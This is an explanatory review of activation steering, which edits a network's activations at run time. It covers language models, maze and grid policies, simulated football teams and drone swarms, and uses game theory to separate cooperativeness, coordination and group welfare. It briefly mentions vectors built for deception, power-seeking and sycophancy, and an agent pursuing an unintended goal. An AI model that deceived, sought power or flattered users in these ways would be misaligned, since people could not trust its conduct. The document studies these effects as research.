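# Activation steering of agent policies and cooperation between agents

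## How activation steering works, and what cooperation between agents means

Activation steering changes a neural network's behavior by editing its activations while it runs. Activations are the numbers the network computes, layer by layer, as it turns an input into an output. Steering does not change the network's weights, which are the numbers set during training that determine how strongly its parts act on one another. For example, to make a language model flatter its users less, an experimenter finds the pattern of activations associated with flattery and subtracts some of it every time the model runs. The change lasts only as long as the experimenter keeps subtracting the pattern.

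Much of the early work steered single language models as they answered questions, though one well-known experiment steered a network trained to find its way through mazes. Researchers have since moved on to agents that deal with other agents. An agent is a system that observes a situation, picks an action, and then picks again in the situation that results. Its policy is the rule that turns its observations into probabilities over actions, and steering can alter that rule with little computation. Researchers steer each member of a group toward cooperation in the hope that the group will work together better, but steering may only make the members more generous, more obedient or easier to exploit, and generous agents can still get in each other's way. Telling these outcomes apart takes some knowledge of how steering works and a little game theory.

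### Building a steering vector

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen. At each layer, every token has an activation, a vector of usually several thousand numbers. Each layer adds its result to this vector instead of overwriting it, making a running total that researchers call the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the total into probabilities for the next token. Steering is mechanically easy because an experimenter can add a vector to the total partway through the layers, and the later layers process it in the same way as anything the earlier layers added.

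The simplest method comes from *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023). Two prompts are run through the model, one for the property wanted ("love") and one for its opposite ("hate"), and the steering vector is the difference between their activations at a chosen layer. But two prompts differ in many ways besides the intended one, and a vector made from a single pair includes all of those differences. The method failed in *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026), which gave language models a questionnaire about moral values. A contrast between two moral outlooks shifted the scores by 20 to 33 points when the experimenters wrote it into the prompt, but when they turned the same contrast into a one-pair vector, they found no setting that worked across the models.

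Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, dealt with the noise by averaging. Their contrast pairs are multiple-choice questions. Both members of a pair contain the same question, but one ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and the other with the letter of the answer that does not. With n pairs, and a⁺ and a⁻ for the activations at that final letter, the steering vector is

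v = (1/n) Σ (a⁺ᵢ − a⁻ᵢ),

the mean difference. Subtraction cancels what the two members of a pair share, and averaging over hundreds of pairs washes out the quirks of particular questions.

However, the vector also keeps any unintended difference that runs through all the pairs. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, built vectors from questions about social norms in which A stood for "taboo", B for "normal" and C for "expected". They then shuffled which letter stood for which label and steered with the old vectors. Under all five reshufflings, the vectors pushed harder towards the old letter than towards the intended meaning. In one of them, the push towards the letter was 3.00 on their log-likelihood scale, while the push towards the meaning was −0.33, or slightly away from it. On a second set of norm questions, the vectors pushed harder towards the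 meaning than the letter, so the problem doesn't always occur. It is an obvious risk in games, where "option A" may well stand for cooperating throughout.

*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) describes another common way to construct a direction. Its title has become the name of the wider field, which looks for directions in activation space that stand for concepts or traits and uses them to read or change behaviour. The method also starts from differences between paired activations, but it applies principal component analysis (PCA), a standard procedure that finds the direction along which a set of points spreads out most. PCA normally begins by subtracting the average of its inputs, which would remove the direction being sought if all the differences pointed the same way. For traits such as honesty, Zou and colleagues therefore flip the sign of every other difference,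 so that the points spread out most along the shared direction. Between 5 and 128 examples are typically enough. PCA returns an axis without indicating which end is which, so a few labelled examples are needed to fix the sign.

### A toy example

Suppose a network is so small that its activation at the chosen layer has two numbers, h = (h₁, h₂). Over a set of cooperative examples the average activation is (2, 1), and over uncooperative ones it is (0.5, 1). The mean difference is v = (1.5, 0). (PCA would find the same axis and return it at length one, as (1, 0) or (−1, 0).)

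Suppose the agent's activation in a new situation is h = (1, 2), and the rest of the network computes the log-odds of cooperating as 0.8h₁ − 0.4h₂. The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of cooperating to the probability of not cooperating. Here they equal 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, so the agent cooperates 50% of the time.

Steering replaces h with

h′ = h + αv,

where α is the steering strength. With α = 2 the activation becomes (1, 2) + 2 × (1.5, 0) = (4, 2). The log-odds rise to 3.2 − 0.8 = 2.4, and the probability of cooperating is 1/(1 + e^−2.4), or about 92%. With α = 1 it would have been 77%, and with α = −2 it would have been 8%.

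The vector v came from the examples alone, not from the rule 0.8h₁ − 0.4h₂. If the later layers had ignored h₁, the examples would have been just as far apart and produced the same v, but adding it would have had no effect. Zou and colleagues make the general point that a direction can be good for reading a concept from a network without being good for controlling the network. They therefore rank the evidence. If a direction predicts the concept, that shows only a correlation. If adding it changes behaviour, that is evidence of a cause. If removing it makes the behaviour fail, that suggests the network needs the direction, and if restoring it brings the behaviour back, that suggests the direction is sufficient. They remove a direction by projecting it out, replacing h with h − (h·v/‖v‖²)v, which sets h₁ to zero in the toy case.

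The toy example makes steering look safer than it is. Its output rule is linear, so more steering always increases cooperation and never does any damage. In a real network, many nonlinear layers follow the edit, and a large enough push gives them activations unlike any that training produced.

### Layer, position and strength

Three choices remain once the vector exists, and experimenters mostly settle them by trial.

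Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer of two versions of Llama 2 Chat, an open model from Meta, and got the largest effects at layer 13 in the smaller version and 14 or 15 in the larger. The activations for examples of a behaviour and of its opposite began to separate about a third of the way through the layers. Later studies often just use a layer near the middle. The Norwegian questionnaire study used layer 15 in models with 28 to 42 layers, without testing other layers, so the choice of layer may explain its failure as much as the one-pair vector does.

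Position means which tokens the vector is added to. The early one-pair method added its vector at the start of the prompt, while Panickssery and colleagues add theirs at every token after the user's prompt, so it acts throughout the reply. On strength, they found that large multipliers made the text worse, as judged by both human readers and GPT-4, and they used a modest range.

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, give the broadest picture of how steering strength affects a model's replies. They built vectors for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The list included personality traits such as agreeableness, misaligned habits such as deception and power-seeking, stock characters such as pirates, public figures such as Marie Curie, and formatting habits. For each behaviour, they wrote five prompts that call for it and five that call for something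 opposite or neutral, and combined each prompt with 20 questions. The vector was the mean difference in layer 15 activations between the two sets. They then steered at strengths from 1 to 20 and had GPT-4.1 score the replies from 0 to 100 for the trait, coherence, and relevance to the question.

Expression of the trait rose with steering strength, peaked at low to moderate values and then fell. Coherence and relevance fell throughout, towards zero at the highest strengths. The strength that brings out the most of a trait therefore already reduces coherence and relevance somewhat, and higher strengths reduce all three. Averaged over all trials, relevance was 44.0 under steering, against 78.6 and 82.4 for two models that had the behaviour described in their prompt, and coherence was 49.3 against about 88. The steering averages appear to include the excessive strengths, so steering at its best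 setting would score higher.

Steering worked much better for some behaviours than for others. On personality traits it scored 90.8, slightly above the 87.9 the same model scored with prompting. On public figures it scored 51.4, compared with 89.1 for prompting. Bas and Novak suggest that a vector can shift a disposition the model already has but cannot supply facts about Marie Curie's life. This is plausible, and mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes to steer agreeableness in a game. However, the ranking of behaviours may not be reliable. When they tested different steering strengths, personality traits peaked lower than stock characters and formatting habits, which is hard to reconcile with the score of 90.8 in the comparison with prompting.

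Bas and Novak also tested whether vectors steer better when the positive and negative examples lie further apart. Across the 50 behaviours, the correlation between separation and success was −0.045, indistinguishable from zero. The toy network shows how this can happen, since a vector's effect depends on what later layers do with the difference between the examples, which separation doesn't measure. It is somewhat unclear what Bas and Novak measured, because they describe separation in one place as a gap between activations and in another as a gap between trait scores. Either way, a clean split between cooperative and uncooperative examples is no evidence that the vector will make an agent cooperate. Using more examples did help. For a "vegan" persona, vectors built from larger sets kept improving at strengths where vectors from small sets had already passed their peak. All of these results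 come from one model, one layer and one automatic judge, and such a judge may well score a caricature of a trait higher than a subtle rendering.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Most experiments on cooperation between language models use some version of the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose, without knowing the other's choice, to cooperate or to defect. If both cooperate, each gets a reward R. If both defect, each gets a punishment P. If only one defects, the defector gets the temptation T and the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff S. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. With the customary numbers it looks like this, the agent's payoff first:

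| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023), in *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, break the game's structure into three properties: both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, and a player's gain from defecting comes at the other's expense. They treat the game as an example of a social dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated but each individual has an incentive not to.

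In every experiment that presents the game as a story, researchers need to check that the story has these properties. When Chan and colleagues had crowdworkers and a language model judge whether written scenarios were prisoner's dilemmas, the false positive rate reached 0.85. If a story lacks the second property, cooperating is the profitable move, so it is not evidence of the agent's character.

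It also matters whether the players will meet again. In a single round, a self-interested player can only justify defecting. When the game repeats, defecting now can lose the partner's cooperation later. Suppose a partner cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever. Defecting against it earns T once and P from then on, while cooperating earns R every time. If each round is followed by another with probability δ, cooperating earns at least as much on average whenever δ is at least (T − R)/(T − P), which is one half with the numbers above. A selfish agent may therefore cooperate steadily in a repeated game, so steady cooperation alone doesn't show that an agent is kind. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 played like the partner described here, defecting for good after a single defection by the other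 player.

Repeated play also reveals an agent's exploitability, which is how far it keeps cooperating with a partner that defects. Over ten rounds against a partner that always defects, an agent that always cooperates earns 0 and the partner earns 50. An agent that plays tit for tat, cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move, earns 9 and the partner earns 14. Against a copy of itself, each of the two agents earns 30. An experiment in which steered agents play only other steered agents therefore cannot distinguish an agent that reciprocates from one that always cooperates.

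Suppose two agents play a single round, each cooperating with probability one half. Each earns 2.25 on average. If the toy vector raises both probabilities to 92%, each agent earns about 2.91. If it steers only one agent, that agent's average falls to 1.62, while its unsteered partner's rises to 3.71. The total still goes up, from 4.5 to about 5.3, so the intervention succeeds by that measure, even though the partner gains at the steered agent's expense.

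### The meeting game

Now suppose that two agents want to meet, and each must go left or right without talking first. They earn a point each if they choose the same side and nothing otherwise. Neither can gain at the other's expense, and both fully intend to cooperate. But if each picks a side at random, they still miss each other half the time. Making them keener to meet does not help, because it gives neither agent a reason to choose one side over the other. This is a coordination game, in which the players do well only if their choices fit together.

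People often coordinate by choosing what the economist Thomas Schelling described as a focal point, an option that stands out to both of them and that each expects the other to notice. A vector that pushed both agents towards "left" would also help them coordinate, but it would encode a convention rather than kindness. If each chose left 92% of the time, they would meet about 85% of the time.

Generosity can even leave both agents worse off. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative Agents*, a unit of its teaching curriculum, describes two friends who want to go to a concert together, one preferring Bach and the other Stravinsky. Going together to Bach gives 2 to the Bach lover and 1 to the friend, Stravinsky reverses this, and splitting up gives nothing to either. Again they cannot talk beforehand. If both insist on their favourite or both give way, they end up at different concerts.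 They meet only when exactly one gives way, which happens with probability 2g(1 − g) if each gives way independently with probability g. That probability is 50% at g = 0.5, but it falls to about 15% if both friends are steered to 92%. The same steering raised both agents' earnings in the prisoner's dilemma, but it lowers them here. Steering one friend to 92% and the other to 8% gets them to the same concert about 85% of the time, usually the one that the less generous friend prefers.

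The stag hunt lies between these cases, because its best outcome requires trust. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) uses a version in which two players get 4 each if both hunt stag and 2 each if both hunt hare. If only one hunts stag, that player gets 0 and the other gets 3. Hunting stag therefore has the higher expected payoff only for a player who thinks the partner is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. Steering might help in this game, but it would have to raise both agents' willingness together, since an agent that hunts stag alone gets nothing.

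Unsteered language models behave differently in the two kinds of game. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review of this literature, describes them as surprisingly cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma and reports the opposite for coordination games. In experiments by Akata and colleagues, GPT-4 did not match a partner that simply alternated between the two players' preferred options, which is about the easiest fair convention. *FAIRGAME* (2025) tested several models of the following generation in repeated rounds of the concert game. All of them improved over the rounds, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet came close to perfect coordination while Llama 3.1 405B stayed largely uncoordinated. These models are old by now, and newer ones probably score differently, but a score in one kind of game is still a poor guide to performance in the other.

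### Cooperativeness, coordination and welfare

Three things are easy to run together here.

Cooperativeness is an agent's tendency to choose actions that help others at some sacrifice or risk to itself. It is the natural target for a steering vector because both the trait and the vector belong to a single agent. The Cooperative AI Foundation admits that cooperativeness is hard to define formally. It also worries that, given a choice of assistants, most people and companies would probably want one that protects their own interests over one that always puts the common good first.

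Coordination is a fit between the choices of two or more agents, so it cannot be measured by questioning agents one at a time. One of the behaviours that Panickssery and colleagues steered has the misleading name "Coordination with Other AIs". In the larger Llama 2 model, their vector raised the score for this behaviour from 0.22 to 0.39. The score is the average probability that the model gives to the answers that match the behaviour on a multiple-choice questionnaire. No other AI takes part, so the score measures only one model's professed willingness to coordinate.

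Group welfare is the outcome for the members as a group, usually measured as the sum or average of their payoffs. It can rise while one member loses, as it did when only one toy agent was steered. It can also stay the same while cooperativeness increases, as in the left-or-right game. An experiment that reports only a higher rate of cooperation has measured only the trait of cooperativeness. Conclusions beyond that trait require each agent's payoffs and a test against a partner that defects.

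### What a steering claim has to rule out

If an agent cooperates more after steering, the concept the vector is supposed to represent may not be the cause. Experimenters need at least three controls before they can attribute the increase to that concept.

Researchers should first steer with a random vector of equal size, because disturbing the network may by itself move the score. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) compared a vector for reducing sycophancy in the open model Qwen3-14B with 320 random directions. Since vectors of equal length can disturb a model to very different degrees, the study scaled each one until it changed the model's output on unrelated prompts by the same amount. The random directions still produced 26.5% of the real vector's effect on average. A steering vector therefore needs to beat random directions, but doing so does not show that it is the only direction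 that works. Other directions that pointed only loosely the same way as the real vector (a cosine of about 0.3) produced 73% of its effect. Reversing the vector is a useful further check, because generic disruption would not move the score in opposite directions. The original vector moved the score by +4.23, and the reversed one moved it by −3.90. These results cover one behaviour at one layer of one model.

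Luo and colleagues also tested their vectors on users who were right. In three of four comparisons, steering made the model better at correcting mistaken users but worse at agreeing with correct ones, which looks more like contrariness than honesty. An equivalent test for games would include situations where cooperating is a bad idea and check whether the steered agent still cooperates.

The next control is to prompt the model instead of steering it. If an instruction such as "be cooperative" works as well as the vector, the vector adds little as a way to change behavior, even if we learn something about the network from it. In a broad comparison, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that no activation steering method had a stronger effect than a well-written prompt without also causing more side effects.

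Finally, researchers have to check that the steered agent still makes sense. Yang and colleagues scored fluency from 0 to 2 and found that the plain mean-difference vector lowered a small Gemma model's score by 0.26 points, compared with 0.01 for the prompt. Researchers also run general knowledge tests, and Panickssery and colleagues found that steering at moderate strengths changed the results little. This check is important in games because a broken agent still makes moves. If a model that cooperates 20% of the time is steered so hard that it picks at random between the two options, its cooperation rate rises to 50%, which could be mistaken for a large success.

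## Redirecting policies trained to find their way through mazes and grids

Reinforcement learning trains a network by letting it act and then making the actions that led to reward more probable. The resulting policies take in an image or a list of numbers and output probabilities for moves. Their behaviour is easy to score because we can check directly whether an agent reached a square, without a second model to grade its replies. This makes them well suited to testing what a steering vector does, first in a single agent and then in teams.

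### A network that walks past the cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined a network that other researchers had trained to find cheese in randomly generated mazes. The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which process an image by sliding small filters over it. At each step, it receives an image of the maze and outputs probabilities for moving up, down, left or right, or staying put. The agent always starts in the bottom-left corner.

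During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right, so finding the cheese and heading for the corner were nearly the same, and the reward could not distinguish between them. When experimenters later put the cheese elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes passed the turning that led to it and continued towards the corner. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, which means that the agent competently pursues a goal its designers did not intend.

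The mazes have no loops, so there is exactly one direct path to any square. The decision square is where the paths to the cheese and to the corner split. In roughly 5,000 mazes with such a square, the agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. Mini and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, and the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese. The model predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4% of mazes. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after allowing for the number of steps, although it doesn't determine how far the agent has to walk. The agent is apparently more likely to go for cheese that looks close in the picture.

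### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

About halfway through the network, the activations are 32,768 numbers arranged in 128 grids of 16 by 16. Each grid, called a channel, works as a rough map of the maze. Mini and colleagues looked through these maps and found 11 channels with high values wherever the cheese was.

They tested these channels by resampling, which means running the network on a second maze and copying the channels' activations into its run on the first. If the channels carry only the cheese's position, this should redirect the agent when the cheese is in a different place in the second maze and change nothing when it is in the same place. Across 200 mazes, the most likely action at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese locations differed and in 11% when they matched. So the channels mostly carry the cheese's position, but they also carry some other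 information.

A control with randomly chosen channels gives weaker evidence that the cheese channels encode the cheese's position. Averaged over every free square in 30 mazes, resampling the 11 cheese channels from mazes with the cheese in a random location changed the action probabilities by 1.26%, compared with 0.88% when the cheese was in the same location. Resampling 11 random channels changed them by 0.54% and 0.60%, with no sign that the cheese's location mattered. The difference for the cheese channels is in the right direction, but Mini and colleagues concede that it is smaller than they would expect if the channels carried only the cheese's position. Averaging over every square probably hides some of the effect, since the policy has little to decide at most squares.

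Next they edited the map by hand, setting a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5 at the point corresponding to a chosen square. The agent often walked towards that square and ignored the real cheese. It was harder to steer the agent to squares far from its usual route to the top-right corner.

To measure this, they removed the cheese from the maze, targeted each square in turn and scored the policy by the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the correct move at each step of the direct path there. In 13-by-13 mazes the average score was 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all eleven edited, using a smaller push of +1.0 in each. At 0.647 per step, the chance of walking a ten-step path without a wrong move is only about 1.3%, and at 0.695 it is about 2.6%. An agent may still arrive after some wrong moves, and the average includes squares that are hard to target, but the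 edits influence the policy's route much more than they control it. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the cheese must also affect behaviour through parts of the network outside the eleven channels.

### The cheese vector and the top-right vector

Mini and colleagues also built two steering vectors at the same layer. For the cheese vector, they ran the network on a maze with the cheese present and the agent at its starting square, ran it again with the cheese removed, and subtracted the second set of activations from the first. Only the cheese differs between the two inputs, so this is about as clean as a contrast pair can be.

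In 100 mazes, subtracting the cheese vector at every step made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision square, but adding it had no effect.

To compute the top-right vector, they altered the maze so that its path reached the top-right corner, then subtracted the original maze's activations from the altered maze's. Adding this vector drew the agent towards the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the agent away, which is the opposite of the earlier pattern.

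The toy network described earlier could not show this asymmetry. Its output was linear, so if subtracting a vector lowered the probability of an action, adding the vector had to raise it. The asymmetry in the maze network must come from the nonlinear layers after the edit. In most of the mazes that Mini and colleagues inspected, subtracting the cheese vector led to the same behaviour as deleting the cheese from the picture. Subtraction seems to cancel the evidence that cheese lies at a particular spot, and adding the vector may make no difference because the network already has that evidence. The vector also worked in other mazes only if their cheese lay within about two squares of the original position, which would not be so if it represented a general attraction to cheese.

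This makes it hard to interpret a vector by its name. The cheese vector made the agent seek cheese less, but probably by keeping it from detecting the cheese rather than by changing its preferences. A vector that stops an agent from defecting might likewise keep it from registering the payoff for defecting, rather than make it care about its partner. The agent could behave the same way under either explanation in the game where the experimenters built the vector, but differently in another game. The asymmetry also weakens reversal as a check on steering vectors, because the cheese vector would have failed that check despite having a specific effect.

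The top-right vector often transferred between mazes. Mini and colleagues hypothesize that the network tracks a priority for going to the corner and that the vector raises it. When they added the top-right vector while subtracting the cheese vector, the agent ignored the cheese and went to the corner, and the two edits did not appear to interfere with each other. Tuning the vectors' multipliers made little difference, and plain addition and subtraction worked best.

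### Why comparing outcomes can fail

Computing the cheese vector required removing the cheese from the maze, but many behaviours don't depend on an object that can be removed. For example, an experimenter may want an agent to prefer one of two equally good routes to a goal. The obvious approach is to record runs along each route and subtract the average activations for one route from those for the other.

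*Policy Gradient Steering* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2026) shows this plan failing in a very small environment. The agent starts on one side of a grid and has to reach a goal on the other by going round either the top or the bottom, which takes at least four moves. Training rewarded only reaching the goal. The trained policy took the upper route 43% of the time and the lower route 57%, and the task was to shift it toward either route without retraining.

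They compared three existing methods that start from labelled activations. The first is the mean difference, which Panickssery and colleagues used on Llama 2. COAST, designed for robot models that take images and instructions, keeps the components of an activation that are typical of successful runs and damps those typical of failures. K-Steer trains a classifier to recognise the desired behaviour from activations and pushes each activation in the direction that raises the classifier's score for that behaviour. For all three methods, they gave every timestep the label of its whole run. If the agent went round the top, the activations from every square it crossed counted as examples of the upper route.

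The figures below are averages over several fits of vectors to the policy's own runs. Fine-tuning means training the network's weights further on the new preference.

| Method | Takes upper route when steered up | Takes lower route when steered down |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 43% | 57% |
| Random vector | 45% | 57% |
| Mean difference | 41% | 52% |
| COAST | 49% | 51% |
| K-Steer | 45% | 56% |
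| Policy Gradient Steering | 82% | 83% |
| Fine-tuning | 86% | 92% |

The three existing methods did not perform meaningfully better than a random vector. COAST's results were near fifty-fifty whichever way the experimenters steered, so it seems to have weakened the policy's preference without redirecting it.

The reason lies at the starting square, where the agent chooses its route. This policy has no memory, so its activations depend only on what it currently observes. At the start it observes the same thing whether it is about to go up or down, so the activation h is the same in both kinds of run, and the mean difference at that square is h − h = 0. The pooled vector isn't zero, because the agent observes different things once it has set off. But those later differences result from the choice of route and have no particular bearing on what produces it.

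A classifier trained on these activations could tell the two routes apart on most squares and still be useless for steering, which is another, easily missed example of the gap between reading and controlling. The maze experiment avoided this problem because its contrast pairs differed in what the network observed at the starting square. The problem is also less likely with language models, because their activations depend on all the text so far, and two prompts with different wording therefore produce different activations before any decision. It can still arise when researchers learn directions from records of language models' games, since moves late in a game show the effects of earlier cooperation as well as its causes.

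### Deriving the vector from a reward

Poupart and colleagues replace the labels with a reward for the behaviour they want. In the grid, a successful run round the top scores +1 and a successful run round the bottom scores −1. For each move in each run, they calculate how the activations would have to change to make that move more likely. They multiply this by how well the run turned out from that point and average over all moves:

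v = average of (Gₜ − b) ∇ₕ log π(aₜ | oₜ).

Here π(aₜ | oₜ) is the probability the policy assigns to action aₜ after observing oₜ, and ∇ₕ is the gradient with respect to the activation h, the direction in which a small change to h raises the log probability fastest. Gₜ is the reward collected from time t onwards, with later rewards optionally discounted. The baseline b is typically the average return, so runs above and below average push the vector in opposite directions. This is the standard policy gradient of reinforcement learning, which is usually used to change the weights. Here it produces one fixed vector, which experimenters add to the activations at every step and can later remove.

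In the toy network from earlier, the log-odds of cooperating were 0.8h₁ − 0.4h₂, so at h = (1, 2) the agent cooperated half the time. Suppose that from this activation the agent cooperated in one run and scored +1, and defected in another and scored −1. The mean difference is zero because the activations are identical. The gradient of the log probability is 0.5 × (0.8, −0.4) = (0.4, −0.2) for cooperating and (−0.4, 0.2) for defecting. Multiplying each gradient by its run's score gives (0.4, −0.2) in both cases, so the average is v = (0.4, −0.2). Unlike the earlier vector of (1.5, 0), v points in the same direction as the output rule's weights, (0.8, −0.4).

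There is also a way to choose the steering strength without trying out many values. The experimenter sets a budget ε for how far the action probabilities may move, measured by the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The strength is then

α = √(2ε / vᵀFv),

where F, the Fisher matrix, measures how sensitive the action probabilities are to small changes in the activation. In the toy network, a budget of 0.1 gives α of about 2.2 and raises the probability of cooperating from 50% to 71%. The formula is an approximation that holds for small changes, but in the grid the measured divergence stayed close to the requested one. Using the same budget for every method also makes comparisons fairer, because none of them can win just by pushing harder.

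With a common budget of 0.1, the new vector sent the agent round the top 80% of the time, and fine-tuning did so 83% of the time. Fine-tuning changed 484 weights, while the vector has 32 numbers. When Poupart and colleagues gave each method one run per route, the vector succeeded 82% of the time steering upwards and 83% downwards, compared with 78% and 86% for fine-tuning. So fine-tuning is slightly stronger overall, but the vector has the advantages of being small, quick to compute and removable. More data didn't reliably help either method. As the number of runs varied between 4 and 64, the vector's success rate ranged from 71% to 86% with no clear trend.

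Adding the same vector at every square can help the agent at one decision and hinder it at a later one. Steering towards the upper route raised the probability of moving up at the starting square from 42% to 73%. In the top-right corner, however, where the agent has to go down to reach the goal, the probability of moving down fell from 93% to 75%, and the agent tried to go up more often. It still reached the goal by a nearly direct path, averaging about 4.5 moves compared with 4.4 before steering, but a longer task would offer more places for such errors.

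Poupart and colleagues then tried chess, using a network trained to predict the moves of human players at a given rating. They fitted one vector for each of three tactics (the fork, the pin and the skewer) from 40 puzzles apiece. Each vector made the correct moves for its own tactic more probable, and using all three together increased the gain on every tactic by at least half. They take this as evidence that the vectors combine constructively, as the two vectors in the maze did. Part of the gain may come from a larger change to the policy, though, since each vector had a budget of 0.1 and the three together moved the policy by 0.69. Fine-tuning did about equally well in combination. The puzzles also measure only how probable the best move is, not whether the network wins more games.

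### Steering a football team

In the same paper, Poupart and colleagues also steered teams. They took four policies for simulated football that other researchers had trained, each with its own style of play. One of them, called group_pressure, constantly wins the ball back but rarely passes. Its players completed 6 passes in an average match, compared with 116 for the policy that passed most. The experimenters fitted a vector to a reward for completed passes, added it to the activations of every player in the team, and compared it with other methods at about the same divergence budget. One of these methods, LoRA, trains a small add-on to the network's weights.

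| Method | Passes attempted | Passes completed | Goal difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 12.8 | 6.0 | +0.2 |
| Random vector | 17.8 | 5.6 | −0.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 10.0 | 4.8 | 0.0 |
| LoRA | 56.4 | 32.0 | −0.4 |
| Policy Gradient Steering | 64.0 | 29.8 | −0.4 |

The vector clearly beat the random one, and this time it also beat fine-tuning. Completed passes rose fivefold, but so did attempted passes, which works out to a completion rate of 47% both before and after steering. A completed pass needs a kicker and a teammate in the right place, so if steering had improved coordination between players, a larger share of passes would probably have arrived. Steering seems instead to have made each player more inclined to pass. Goal difference did not improve, but with a spread of about one goal between matches, the experiment could not have detected a modest change in either direction.

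Results for other objectives support this reading. Winning back possession depends on several players closing in together, so it is hard to credit any one player's action. When Poupart and colleagues fitted vectors for this objective from each policy's own matches, three of the four policies won the ball back slightly less often, and the fourth went from 40.8 to 42.6 times a match, a change well within the noise. Even vectors meant to increase passing did not always work, and one cut completed passes from 70 to 28 in a policy that already passed often.

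Giving every player the same vector may be part of the problem. In the concert game, the friends did best when one gave way and the other didn't, and a football team also needs its players to do different things. Poupart and colleagues tried a separate vector for each playing position and got 26 completed passes, compared with 17 for a shared vector and 15 for a separate vector for each player. Results varied too much between matches to tell whether these differences were real, and goal difference was no better than without steering.

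In one test, the experimenters fitted a vector using goals as the reward in matches against a particular opponent. With the vector, group_pressure went from losing to that opponent by an average of 1.0 goals to winning by 0.2. When the team played a copy of itself, the same vector lowered its goal difference from +0.2 to −0.4. The experimenters ran too few matches to show that the improvement is real, but if it is, it was an adaptation to one opponent.

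### Keeping drones apart and in formation

The best evidence that activation edits can improve coordination comes from a policy that controls eight small flying robots (quadrotors) in a room full of obstacles. All eight run the same network, and each observes its own state, its two nearest neighbours and the obstacles around it. They were trained together, and each was rewarded for approaching its own goal and penalised for colliding with obstacles or other robots.

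In *Latent Activation Editing*, Das, Chiu and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the remaining collisions. A small classifier reads the network's activations at one layer, which consist of 30 numbers, and detects when they resemble those that come before a crash. A second small network then predicts the activations ten steps closer to that crash, and this prediction replaces the real activations. The robot therefore reacts as if the danger were closer than it is and swerves earlier.

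The edit cut total collisions from 5,623 to 583 in 2,600 set-ups chosen because the unedited policy crashed in all of them. Some of this drop could come from merely disturbing the flights, since the simulator had no randomness and would otherwise have repeated each crash exactly, but the improvement persisted when Das and colleagues restored the noise. The share of robots that reached their goals safely rose by much less, from 58% to 64%. Since 2,175 of the set-ups were now free of collisions, about a fifth of the robots must have stayed safe without reaching their goals. The edit covered only the activations that represent neighbours and obstacles. When the experimenters extended it to those that represent the robot's own motion, collisions rose to 67,951.

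Avoiding collisions takes only modest coordination, and many of the collisions were presumably with obstacles. Flying in formation is a stricter test because each robot's correct position depends on where the others are. In *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing*, Das, Chiu and colleagues (2026) used the same policy and tried to make two groups of four robots each hold a square while flying to their goals. They first trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the activations as a few active features, and selected the features most correlated with how square the group was. Then they used reinforcement learning to train a small steering network, leaving the original policy unchanged. At every step, this network takes information about the robot's teammates as input and outputs two numbers, m and c, for each selected feature ℓ, which becomes mℓ + c.

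Formation error is the average relative deviation of the distances between robots from those of a perfect square. Over 1,000 set-ups, it fell from 0.280 to 0.086, while the share of robots reaching their goals safely barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.4%. Fine-tuning the policy on the same reward for the same number of steps reduced the error only to 0.199 and lowered safe arrivals to 89%.

However, the improvement came from a trained controller that responds to its teammates, which is very different from adding a fixed vector. When Das and colleagues pushed the activations along a single fixed feature direction, formation error rose to 0.466, worse than with no steering. This makes sense, because holding a square requires one robot to speed up while another slows down, and a constant push cannot differ between them. Acting on the activations also seemed to matter, since a controller with the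 same information and reward that corrected the motor commands directly lowered the error only to 0.247. The robots had no conflicting interests, so the experiment doesn't show whether steered agents can be exploited.

### Other policies trained together

Researchers have edited the internals of jointly trained policies in a few other settings, usually to understand the policies. In *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the policies predict concepts that people have names for, such as position, orientation and strategy, then use those predictions to choose actions. When the experimenters overrode only a few of these concepts in two-against-two games of tag, the team won less often than it did with no intervention. With only orientation and position overridden, the agents bumped into each other more and became easier to tag.

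*Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) uses a similar technique to detect coordination in three environments from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent test games. If interfering with an agent's concepts about the others hurts performance, the agents were probably coordinating; otherwise, they were probably acting independently. The paper doesn't aim to increase coordination, but its test would be useful on a steered team.

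*Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) uses "team steering" to mean an extra reward during training, not activation steering. *G2MAF* (2026) adjusts frozen cooperative policies while they run, including in small StarCraft battles, but it guides their choice of actions with gradients rather than a steering vector.

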